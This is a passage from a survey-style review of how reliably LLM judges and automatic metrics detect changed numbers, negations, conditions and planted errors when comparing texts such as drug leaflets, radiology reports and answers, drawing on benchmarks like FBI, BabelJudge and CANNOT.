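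| Language | Chose the original | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% |

These figures combine all five kinds of damage and both severities. KC gives no separate result for changed numbers, so the 81.5% for English is not a detection rate for wrong values. The design implies only 40 judgments on changed numbers per language, 20 at each severity, which would be too few for a precise estimate. KC also doesn't explain how severity affects the size of a numerical change, or what happens when a response contains no digits.

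The judge could answer "tie", but KC's accuracy formula leaves ties out. A judge that overlooked a changed number might well call the two responses a tie. This is the most relevant kind of mistake here, and it would not lower the judge's accuracy.

The task is also different from checking a candidate against a reference. The judge knew the original question but not which response was the original. If one response dates a battle to 1415 and the other to 1418, it can spot the difference and still choose wrongly because it doesn't know the date. A judge comparing a leaflet with an approved text needs no medical knowledge to see that the doses differ. *BabelJudge* is thus a useful design for testing preferences between responses, but it leaves the error rate for changed numbers open. (The FBI benchmark, another collection of deliberately damaged answers, includes number errors too.)

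### Rounding and "very close" values

A judge can also be too strict about numbers. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (Devasier, Putta and colleagues, 2026), a large Qwen3 model wrote factual claims from OECD statistics. Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 70B then checked each claim against the data behind it. The claims could use rounded numbers, since "12.4%" sounds more natural than "12.3718%".

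Llama often marked a claim false if it involved any rounding, so Devasier and colleagues changed the prompt to allow minor rounding differences. With the new prompt, Llama marked only about 1% of the 103,880 claims false. Qwen3 marked 5.3% false, and most of those verdicts were also due to rounding. Devasier and colleagues don't give Llama's rate under the old prompt, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The remaining false alarms kept claims out of the dataset, because a claim was included only if both models accepted it. Qwen3 rejected 4,679 claims that Llama had accepted.

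Some strict prompts have no rule for rounded numbers. *Setoka* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, reserves a similarity score of 1.0 for answers that are fully equivalent, including their numbers, dates and units. Its rubric doesn't mention rounding, so the judge has to decide whether 12.4% fully matches 12.37%.

Loosening the prompt too far makes the judge accept wrong answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, use DeepSeek-V3.2 to grade answers that fail an exact match. For numerical questions, their prompt requires values to be "equal or very close", with no limit on how close. One of their test questions asks when the American judge Louis B. Garippo was born (June 4, 1931). An answer of June 4, 1932 is wrong, but it could pass as "very close" because the two years differ by only 0.05%.

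The years 1931 and 1932 differ by about 0.05%, almost exactly the relative difference between 3.14 and 3.1416. *MDK12-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of school exam questions, uses the second pair to show why exact matching is too strict and an LLM judge is more useful. Most people would accept 3.14 for pi but reject 1932 for 1931, so numerical closeness alone cannot determine whether an answer is correct. A capable judge may well make the same distinction, but the wording "very close" does not require it to.

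A stated tolerance can also fail if it ignores the unit. The science-olympiad prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) accepts a number that matches the reference to within rounding at one decimal place, such as 6.69 for 6.7. That works for numbers of that size, but doses of 5 mg and 40 mg, written as 0.005 g and 0.04 g, both round to 0.0 g. Taken literally, the rule would accept 40 mg when the reference is 5 mg, a dose eight times too high.

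Another experiment by Devasier and colleagues shows how much the limit matters. They hid the number in each claim and asked a smaller Qwen3 model to fill it in from memory. For a true value v and a tolerance p, they counted any guess between v ÷ (1 + p) and v × (1 + p) as correct. The model scored 2.0% when the guess had to be exact, 14.9% at p = 0.25 and 47.1% at p = 2. A wide range is reasonable for testing whether a model roughly remembers a statistic, but for the 5 mg dose, p = 2 would accept anything from 1.7 to 15 mg.

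A narrower rule for rounding is to round the more precise value to the same number of decimal places as the other, then require an exact match. If the data give 12.37%, a claim of 12.4% passes and 12.3% fails, whereas an absolute tolerance of 0.1 percentage points would accept both. The rule still needs an exception for doses and deadlines, where even a correctly rounded value may not be precise enough.

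## Negations, conditions and connectives

A program can compare 5 with 50 without interpreting the rest of the sentence, but it can't do this with "not", because the effect of a negation depends on its scope (the part of the sentence it governs). Conditional words such as "if" and "unless" also have scope, so two texts can use the same words and give different advice.

### What a "not" governs

"Not all patients improved" is true if at least one patient did not improve. "All patients did not improve" can mean the same thing, or it can mean that no patient improved.

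| Patients who improved | "Not all patients improved" | "All patients did not improve", read as "nobody did" | "All patients did not improve", read as "not everybody did" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | True | True |
| 60 | True | False | True |
| 100 | False | False | False |

Whether the two sentences are equivalent therefore depends on the reading, and only the surrounding text can show which reading is intended. A judge that must answer yes or no cannot report the ambiguity.

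People also disagree about the scope of a negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, negated ordinary questions by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They asked an LLM, GPT-5.6 Luna, whether each negation governed the whole original question. Luna rejected 16.9% of the 126,756 negated questions on this ground, and 84% of the rejected ones used "never", which adds a claim about time. When three of the researchers checked 240 questions themselves, they all agreed about scope on 77% of them, compared with more than 99% for grammar. Luna matched their majority view on scope 85% of the time.

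It can also be unclear how much of a sentence a condition applies to. "Stop the drug and call a doctor if a rash appears" could mean that everyone should stop the drug, or only people with a rash. Moving the condition to the front ("If a rash appears, stop the drug and call a doctor") removes the first reading without adding or deleting a word.

### Negation without "not", antonyms and double negation

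A search for the word "not" misses many negations. "The drug failed to reduce pain" means that it did not reduce pain, and implies that someone expected it to. "Without effusion" reverses "with effusion". *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), a test of models that read chest X-rays, rewrites a negated answer as "absence of X", "X is not present", "no evidence of X" and "clear of X". Its fixed program for catching contradictions needed a longer handwritten list of negation phrases to cover these.

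"The patient denies chest pain" and "the patient has no chest pain" are not always interchangeable. The first reports what the patient said, while the second states a fact. A clinician may treat them as the same entry, but if the patient is hiding chest pain, only the second statement is false.

Replacing a negation with an antonym often changes the meaning. "The tumour did not grow" is not equivalent to "the tumour shrank", because the tumour may have stayed the same size. Replacing "not alive" with "dead" preserves the meaning because there is no third possibility.

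Similarly, two negations don't always cancel. "The reflex was not absent" means that it was present, but "this side effect is not uncommon" claims less than "this side effect is common". They also fail to cancel when another verb stands between them, so "the doctor did not say that the drug was not safe" doesn't mean that the doctor said it was safe. A rule that counted negations and treated every even number as none would get the last two examples wrong.

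### "Unless", "only if", "and" and "or"

The dosing advice tells patients over 65 to take the drug "unless they have kidney disease". The table shows which behaviour complies with each of four versions of that instruction.

| Kidney disease? | Takes the drug? | "Take it unless…" | "Take it if you do not have…" | "Take it only if…" | "Do not take it unless…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Complies | Complies | Violates | Violates |
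| No | No | Violates | Violates | Complies | Complies |
| Yes | Yes | Complies | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Yes | No | Complies | Complies | Complies | Complies |

The first two versions are equivalent, and so are the last two. If K stands for "has kidney disease" and T for "takes the drug", the first pair means ¬K → T and the second means T → K, where ¬ is "not" and → is "if … then". The two pairs give opposite instructions to patients with healthy kidneys.

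In the third row, strict logic and ordinary reading give different results. Logically, "take it unless you have kidney disease" doesn't specify what patients with kidney disease should do. Most readers of a leaflet would read it as a warning to those patients, which changes "complies" to "violates" in that row of the first column. A judge that follows the stricter logic could accept a text that drops the warning.

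"And" and "or" are easier to tabulate. Suppose a leaflet lists the symptoms that call for a doctor:

| Fever | Rash | "Call if you have a fever and a rash" | "Call if you have a fever or a rash" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Call | Call |
| Yes | No | No instruction | Call |
| No | Yes | No instruction | Call |
| No | No | No instruction | No instruction |

Swapping "and" for "or" in a condition with two symptoms changes the advice for everyone with exactly one of them. Under a negation, however, "or" normally joins two denials, so "the patient does not have a fever or a rash" means no fever and no rash. In symbols, ¬(F ∨ R) is equivalent to ¬F ∧ ¬R, where ∨ is "or" and ∧ is "and". A judge has to recognise this equivalence to avoid reporting a difference between two texts that mean the same thing.

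Comparing the numbers in two texts does not catch a change from "at least" to "at most", because the number stays the same. Two tablets is the only dose that satisfies both "take at least two tablets" and "take at most two tablets". Texts with different numbers can also mean the same thing, as "more than four tablets" and "at least five tablets" do if nobody splits a tablet.

Quantifiers such as "all", "most" and "some" usually give one-way entailment. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) gives the example that "most students passed the exam" entails "some students passed the exam", but not the other way round. Scope can reverse the direction. "Stop the trial if some patients relapse" entails "stop the trial if most patients relapse", because if most patients relapse, some do.

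Many single-word edits do not change the meaning, so they can serve as controls. For example, "every patient" can become "each patient", "stop if a rash appears" can become "stop when a rash appears", and "a fever and no rash" can become "a fever but no rash".

### Negation in older automatic metrics

Research on automatic metrics has concentrated on plain negation. Many metrics of the early 2020s relied on BERT, an older language model, and inherited its weak response to "not". Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, describe earlier experiments that showed this. In one, which used 20 sentences, BERT-based metrics gave the negated versions high similarity scores. In another, scores fell as researchers damaged sentences in other ways, but stayed fairly high for negated sentences.

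Zeidler, Opitz and Frank (2022), in *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation*, compared metrics with human ratings more systematically. They collected 939 already-rated sentence pairs, each differing in one respect, and sorted them into 11 types. The metrics include BERTScore, which matches the words of two sentences by how close their vectors are, and SMATCH, which compares graphs of who did what to whom. The table gives average scores, rescaled from 0 to 1, for the 877 pairs from the SICK dataset.

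| Difference between the sentences | People | BERTScore | SMATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Antonym | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Swapped roles | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Active and passive | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

BERTScore rated negated pairs well above active–passive pairs, which normally mean the same thing. SMATCH gave active–passive pairs near-perfect scores but lowered the score only slightly for negation, probably because "not" adds only one small element to the graph.

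The human average of 0.60 for negated pairs seems high because SICK asked people how related two sentences were. Zeidler and colleagues note that negation and antonyms lower the ratings more in STS, where people rated similarity.

### CANNOT and NegBLEURT

Anschütz and colleagues tried to fix the metrics with training data. Their dataset, CANNOT, has 68,780 sentence pairs, half negated and half paraphrased. Most of the negated pairs came from a collection of Wikipedia claims and false versions of them. The researchers kept only pairs with similar wording and length, to exclude errors other than negation. They also wrote a program that adds or removes a negation at the verb, and used it on 2,110 sentences from online reviews. A language model then paraphrased the original sentences to create pairs with the same meaning.

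They labelled negated pairs 0 and paraphrases 1, and mixed in 9,264 human-rated machine translations so that the metric would stay sensitive to other errors. They trained two models on this data. NegBLEURT started from a very small version of BLEURT, a metric that takes both sentences as input together and predicts a quality score, and NegMPNet started from the encoder MPNet.

The main test was DEMETR, a set of translations with deliberate errors. It measures a metric's sensitivity as the scaled difference between the metric's scores for the intact translation and the damaged one, so higher values are better.

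| Error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Replaced number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Shuffled words | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The gain on negation is large, and the gain on antonyms suggests that the models learned to do more than detect the word "not". But the training helped little with numbers, so training a metric on one kind of critical detail does not necessarily improve it on another. NegBLEURT's low score for shuffled words may come from its starting model, which is a different and smaller version of BLEURT than BLEURT-20.

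NegMPNet also got worse at search. Its average score on 20 retrieval tasks fell from 43.1 to 36.1, and its score on one of them, matching scientific claims with evidence, fell from 65.6 to 30.8. The encoder that Habibullah and colleagues trained on near-miss maths problems had a similar decline.

The program that writes the negations handles only verbs, and it turns "I have not yet been there" into a sentence with a stray "yet". DEMETR contains only errors, so it can't show whether NegBLEURT would wrongly penalize a harmless edit, such as replacing "was present" with "was not absent".

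### Answering a negated question

Much newer models still have trouble with negation, at least when they answer questions. In a study released in October 2026, Yoon and colleagues asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second question. After filtering, the benchmark had 105,048 pairs from six sources, covering factual recall, logical reasoning and questions about images. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

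| Model | Repeated its answer under negation |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |

When the models did change their answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

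Yoon and colleagues also examined the internal workings of four of the models. In Gemma 3 12B, negation reduces attention to the words that point to the original answer ("Spain", for example) and strengthens a few alternatives. One component's attention to those words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. So when the model failed, the negation usually did affect it, but too weakly to change the answer. Training that strengthened the effect raised the share of changed answers from 46.9% to 85.0% on the five sources not used in training.

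These rates may overstate how often models misread ordinary negation. People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model might reasonably take one for a typing mistake. The benchmark checks also did not cover whether questions sounded natural.

More importantly, answering a negated question is a different task from comparing two texts. The answering model has to reject its first answer and find another, whereas a judge sees both texts and only has to say whether they agree. GPT-5.6 Luna did both in this study. When answering, it repeated its first answer about half the time. When judging whether two answers by Gemma 3 12B were the same, it agreed with the human majority in 100 of 102 cases. The 52% is therefore not an estimate of its error rate as a judge. However, those comparisons were between short answers like "Madrid" and "Paris", so they don't show how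 well Luna would compare two paragraphs that differ by a "not".

### Reversed findings in radiology reports

Pearson, Adnan and Abdallah (2025) ran the most direct clinical test in *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER*. They asked four small open models to score the similarity of two reports out of 10, focusing on technical content. Some pairs were identical. In others, Llama 3.1 had rewritten the report and was meant to change only one negation.

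| Judge | Identical reports | Reports with a changed negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| BioMistral 7B | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.0 | 7.8 |

Llama 3.1 reacted most to negation, but its average score for a negated pair would still pass a threshold of 8. BioMistral and Llama 2 scored even identical reports so low that no threshold would work well for them. In two of the three examples that Pearson and colleagues print, the rewrite reversed two findings instead of the intended one, so the small drops in score sometimes reflect more than one error. Larger judges may behave differently. Aksoy and colleagues found that scores for a sentence and its negation vary widely between judges, even those from the same vendor.

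Asking a judge for a list of errors instead of a score can produce the opposite problem, where it flags harmless differences as significant. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, had eight models mark the differences between paired radiology reports and say which ones mattered clinically. The 400 pairs came from *ReEvalMed* (2025), half with a significant error and half with a harmless variation. GPT-5.1 flagged 98.5% of the significant errors but correctly passed only 42.5% of the harmless variations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better balanced, at 91.5% and 84.0%. Negation is one of 12 kinds of change in the set, but Lu and colleagues don't report it separately. If the pairs are spread evenly over the rarer kinds, only about ten in each half involve negation.

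*RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the contradiction rule into its scoring. An LLM splits both reports into single findings and pairs those that match, but it may not pair two statements that cannot both be true. "Effusion" and "no effusion" therefore get no credit for sharing a word. A fixed program then computes the score. RadSEM scored a rewrite with synonyms higher than one with antonyms in 597 of 599 cases.

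That result shows that RadSEM ranks the two rewrites correctly, but not that it gives a reversed finding a low score. Suppose a reference lists four abnormal and six normal findings, and the candidate negates one abnormal finding. If everything else matches, RadSEM's formula still gives the candidate 0.86. RadSEM also removes recommendations before scoring, so changing the condition in "repeat the scan if symptoms persist" would not affect the score.

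### Conditions, exceptions and contracts

The evidence on conditions is mostly indirect. Deleting a condition such as "unless they have kidney disease" is an omission, and Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that judges are much worse at detecting omissions than other errors. They gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note about it, then checked how often a flawed note scored below the intact version. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79–0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50–0.63 for missing ones.

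An omission should be easier to spot between two versions of a leaflet than between a transcript and a note, because the two versions share much more wording. But Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test that gives models the original and edited texts side by side. Models did well at finding insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on omissions. Neither test measures deleted exceptions separately.

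In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) altered more than 7,500 contracts and asked four models whether each contained a discrepancy. On the larger of the two contract collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 90–96% of the altered contracts, depending on the type of change, but its accuracy was only 47–50%, so it must have flagged most of the unaltered ones too. The changes fall into broad types such as ambiguity, omission and inconsistency. Changing "unless" to "only if" could fall under several of these, and the paper has no separate results for it.

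When a software requirement changes, the system in *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) finds which other requirements are affected, with 85.7% recall on an industrial dataset. It does not decide whether the old and new wording of a requirement are equivalent.

None of these studies reports a false-acceptance rate for cases where "unless" is swapped with "only if", "at least" with "at most", or "all" with "most", or where a negation moves to another part of the sentence. They also report no false-alarm rate for harmless edits to these words, such as replacing "unless you have" with "if you do not have". Good results on an inserted "not" are weak evidence about any of these cases, because a judge can spot a new "not" without working out which part of the sentence it negates.

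## Errors the judge misses and errors it notices without lowering the score

A judge that gives the "50 mg" text a high score may have missed the changed dose. It may also have noticed the change and treated it as minor, or called it dangerous and still given a high score. The score is the same in each case, but the remedies differ, because telling the judge to check more carefully won't help if it has already found the error.

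### From a changed dose to a lower score

A changed detail reliably lowers the score only if the judge gets four things right.

| Step | What the judge has to do | How it can fail on the "50 mg" text |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find that the doses differ | The explanation never mentions the dose |
| Weigh | Decide that the difference matters | The explanation calls it a small discrepancy |
| Score | Lower the score or change the verdict | The explanation warns of an overdose, and the score is 9 out of 10 |
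| Rely on the reference | Treat the reference as correct | The judge has learned that 50 mg is the usual dose, so it accepts the candidate |

Researchers can rarely observe these steps directly, so they usually rely on the judge's written explanation. The explanation is useful, but a model can detect a difference without mentioning it, or mention one that did not affect the score.

### FBI: planted errors without a reference

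*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduces FBI, a benchmark of 2,400 altered answers. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then altered its own answers in specified ways. Of the altered answers, 1,884 contain an error from one of 22 categories, such as a changed number ("1987" to "1887") or a reversed fact ("will have" to "won't have"). The other 516 are harmless rewordings. Graduate students checked the planted errors and kept those that should lower the score.

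The five judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B and Prometheus 2, a model trained for grading. All are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In the simplest test, the judge saw a question and one answer, with no reference answer. Doddapaneni and colleagues compared its scores for the original and altered answers under five prompts, which ranged from a bare request for a score to a detailed rubric. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo failed to lower its score under the best and worst prompt for each error. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts because some of its printed rates don't match those counts and a few exceed 100%.

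| Planted error | Total | Missed, best prompt | Missed, worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 74 | 44 (59%) | 59 (80%) |
| Reversed fact | 91 | 42 (46%) | 63 (69%) |
| Deleted fact | 69 | 44 (64%) | 68 (99%) |
| Wrong unit | 77 | 11 (14%) | 35 (45%) |
| Wrong calculation | 149 | 28 (19%) | 52 (35%) |

The other judges did worse on changed numbers. With the plain prompt that asks for an explanation and a score, Claude 3 Opus missed 66 of 74 and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 63.

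GPT-4-Turbo probably did better on calculations and units because these errors were in answers to reasoning problems, where a wrong step often contradicts the rest of the answer. A date like "1887" that appears only once contradicts nothing else in the answer, so the judge may have missed many errors because it lacked the relevant knowledge, the same limitation as in *BabelJudge*.

Newer evidence also suggests that judges need to see the text they are checking against. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges that saw the source document had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.775, while judges without it reached at most 0.587. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on good answers and on bad ones, so guessing gives 0.5.) Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing document. An Opus model without the source scored 0.217 on a measure that combines precision and recall,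 while a Gemini model with the source scored 0.336.

Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that GPT-4-Turbo did better with simple prompts than with detailed ones. I doubt this because of how the model scored harmless rewordings. The plain prompt with an explanation lowered the score for 46% of altered factual answers, compared with 24–27% for the three more detailed prompts, but it also changed the score for 29% of the harmless rewordings, compared with 3–4%. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves about 17 points for the plain prompt and 21–23 for the detailed ones. The comparison is rough because the rewordings cover every type of task, but much of the plain prompt's advantage was probably unstable scoring.

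Showing GPT-4-Turbo the original and altered answers together helped somewhat. With the prompt that worked best for changed numbers, it preferred the original in both orders for 45 of 74 pairs. It judged both answers good for 10 pairs, and its choice depended on the order for the remaining 19. It never preferred the altered answer in both orders.

### Planted errors and newer judges

No one appears to have rerun FBI's items on judges from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which seven judges chose between a correct answer and a flawed one. GPT-4o wrote both answers for questions with known solutions, and planted an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or an omission in one of them. On the full set of 2,092 pairs, most judges chose correctly more than 90% of the time for most types of error.

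They did much worse on 139 pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made harder. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Invented facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 52% |

GPT-4o-mini chose the answer with the invented fact in nearly three-quarters of the pairs, perhaps because the extra detail made that answer look more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge overall, usually chose the answer that left out a qualification. There are only 39 pairs with invented facts and 30 with omissions, so small differences between judges could easily be due to chance.

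These judges also had no reference, and they picked a winner instead of giving a score, so the results measure how well they detect and weigh errors from memory. The results suggest that judges have improved a lot on obvious errors since FBI, but the two tests use different items and the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Perfect scores and strict judges

In another FBI test, much closer to checking a leaflet against an approved text, the judge saw the original answer, labelled as the reference, and scored the altered answer out of 10. GPT-4-Turbo gave a perfect score to 53 of 483 altered factual answers (11%). Without a reference, it had failed to lower its score for 54–76% of the same answers.

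Those figures are not directly comparable, because Doddapaneni and colleagues changed the definition of a missed error. Suppose a judge gives both the original and the altered answer 9 out of 10. Without a reference, this counts as a miss because the score did not fall, but with a reference it counts as a detection because the altered answer did not get a 10. The reference very likely helped, but the change of measure exaggerates the improvement by an unknown amount. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges on altered research reports, avoids this problem by requiring the original to score higher than the altered version.

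The full range of scores is more informative than the share of 10s.

| Judge and planted error | 10 | 9 | 8 | Below 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, changed number | 6 | 21 | 15 | 32 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, reversed fact | 0 | 11 | 4 | 76 |
| Llama-3-70B, changed number | 2 | 53 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3-70B, reversed fact | 0 | 37 | 19 | 30 |

GPT-4-Turbo lowered the score much more for reversed facts than for changed numbers. A user who set the threshold for equivalence at 9 would accept 27 of the 74 changed numbers (36%).

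Among judges given a reference answer, Llama-3-70B did best by FBI's measure. It gave a perfect score to only 6 altered factual answers, about 1%. But it gave one to only 13% of the harmless rewordings, so it was strict with nearly everything. If a score of 9 were enough to pass, it would accept 55 of the 69 answers with a changed number that it scored (80%). Doddapaneni and colleagues don't report how many harmless rewordings got a 9, so it is unclear whether any threshold would separate the rewordings from the errors.

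| Judge | Perfect scores, altered factual answers | Perfect scores, harmless rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 11% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 33% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1% | 13% |
| Prometheus 2 | 62% | 38% |

By this rough test, GPT-4-Turbo was best at telling altered factual answers from harmless rewordings, because it favored the rewordings by the largest margin when giving perfect scores. Prometheus 2 gave perfect scores to the altered answers more often than to the rewordings, even though its makers trained it to grade.

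### Leniency on short answers

The same Llama model was lenient on a different task. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, asked language models to mark short answers to 400 trivia questions as "correct" or "incorrect", using a list of reference answers. To estimate leniency, they assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊, whatever the answer. A wrong answer then gets through with probability

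(1 − P_c) × P₊,

and the judge rejects a right answer with probability

(1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊).

| Judge | P_c | P₊ | Implied false acceptances | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | under 1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Most of the judges, though not JudgeLM, tended to accept an answer when in doubt (P₊ was well above 0.5). The percentages are estimates from a simple model of the judge, not direct counts of errors.

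Llama-3 70B was one of the more lenient judges when it had to choose between two words, and one of the strictest when it could give up to 10 points. The tasks differ in other ways too, but strictness evidently isn't a fixed trait of a model, so a user who changes the scoring rule has to measure it again.

Leniency also depended on the type of error. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were under-specified. One under-specified answer listed the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without the numbers that identify the last three. Some judges also made the opposite mistake, occasionally rejecting an answer that Thakur and colleagues had copied word for word from the reference.

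### When the explanation names the error

Doddapaneni and colleagues also looked for errors that appeared in a judge's explanation but did not lower its score. For altered answers whose score had not fallen, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether GPT-4-Turbo's explanation reported a mistake. The results below are for the 483 altered factual answers, judged without a reference.

| Prompt | Score fell | Mistake in explanation only | No sign of the mistake |
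|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 220 | 21 | 239 |
| With a rubric | 131 | 31 | 321 |
| Told to check for hallucination | 127 | 111 | 245 |
| Hallucination check and rubric | 114 | 78 | 291 |

Under every prompt, the judge's explanation didn't mention more than half of the unpenalised errors, so the main problem was failure to detect them. But with the prompt to check for hallucination (invented content), the explanation mentioned a mistake in 111 of the 356 cases where the score stayed the same (31%). These included 23 of the 59 cases with reversed facts and 16 of the 56 with changed numbers. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have misread some explanations or counted complaints about something other than the planted error.

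Much newer judges can also notice an error and still give a high score. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 real exam answers by high-school students, with a reference solution and a marking scheme. In one answer, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "Major Error" in its explanation but awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert grader awarded 2.

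Gemini gave credit for later steps that would have been correct if the first step had been. Some exam boards allow this, but the marking scheme was stricter. In another case, Gemini identified that a student had not proved a general claim and had summed a series incorrectly, but it still gave 10 points where the expert gave 5.

Mao and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens. Gemini's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the answers, and GPT-5.2's on 41.1%. Two human graders never differed that much on a sample of 50. Of Gemini's 64 large disagreements, 26 were mainly about how heavily to penalise an error. Grading a solution is a different task from comparing two leaflets, but the same leniency would be dangerous with leaflets. The "50 mg" text is right except for one word, so a judge that gives credit for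 the rest will score it highly.

The rating scale can also hide a problem that the judge has noticed. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated single responses without a reference. Preferred responses nearly always got high scores, often above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred response a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs. When the judge has to give a whole number, the score may not show that it is slightly less confident in an answer.

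There is some evidence that models form a judgment and turn it into a score in separate stages. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model's judgment changes when it has to answer "true" or "false" instead of giving a rating from 1 to 5. In the open models studied, shared layers compute a graded judgment, and fragile, format-specific components turn it into an answer. A judge could therefore plausibly detect an error internally without lowering the score, although the study concerns answer formats and does not trace a planted error through the model.

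A second model can check whether an explanation supports its score. The auditing prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) marks the two as inconsistent if the explanation describes a materially different level of quality. It would probably flag "dangerous overdose" next to a 9. It might well pass "minor dose discrepancy" next to a 9, because that score fits the explanation and the mistake lies in the word "minor". (Prompts that make the judge list every difference before scoring address detection more directly.)

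### When the judge trusts its memory over the reference

A judge may also be given the right reference and not use it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this on about 3,450 questions from four datasets. They replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one, either a random answer of the same type or a plausible mistake written by GPT-5. They then paired the original and swapped references with full-sentence answers that agreed with one or the other. The judge had to mark each answer against the reference it was given, even if that reference was false.

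One question asks how many University of California schools there are. When the reference answer is swapped from 10 to 126, "There are 126 UC schools" should pass and "There are 10" should fail. A judge that relies on its own knowledge gets both wrong. Comparing the numbers with a program avoids both errors.

All thirteen judges were less accurate with randomly swapped references, but some lost much more accuracy than others. The table shows their errors on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges did worst.

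| Judge | Rejected an answer that matched the swapped reference | Accepted an answer that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 53% | 77% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 85% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 6% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 8% |

False acceptances matter more for catching changed details than the false alarms that Lee and colleagues emphasise. False acceptances also persist in judges that otherwise do well. GPT-5 almost never rejected a matching answer, but it still accepted 8% of the contradictory ones. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's false alarms fell from 86% to about 40%, and GPT-5's false acceptances fell from 8% to about 4%.

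Further results suggest that the judges' own knowledge causes these errors. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference, accuracy hardly fell. Swapping in a famous person caused more errors than swapping in an obscure one, and facts that rarely change caused more errors than facts that change quickly. Larger models were not consistently better.

The researchers tried to fix the problem in GPT-4o with different prompts. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped when they swapped the reference.

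| Prompt | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
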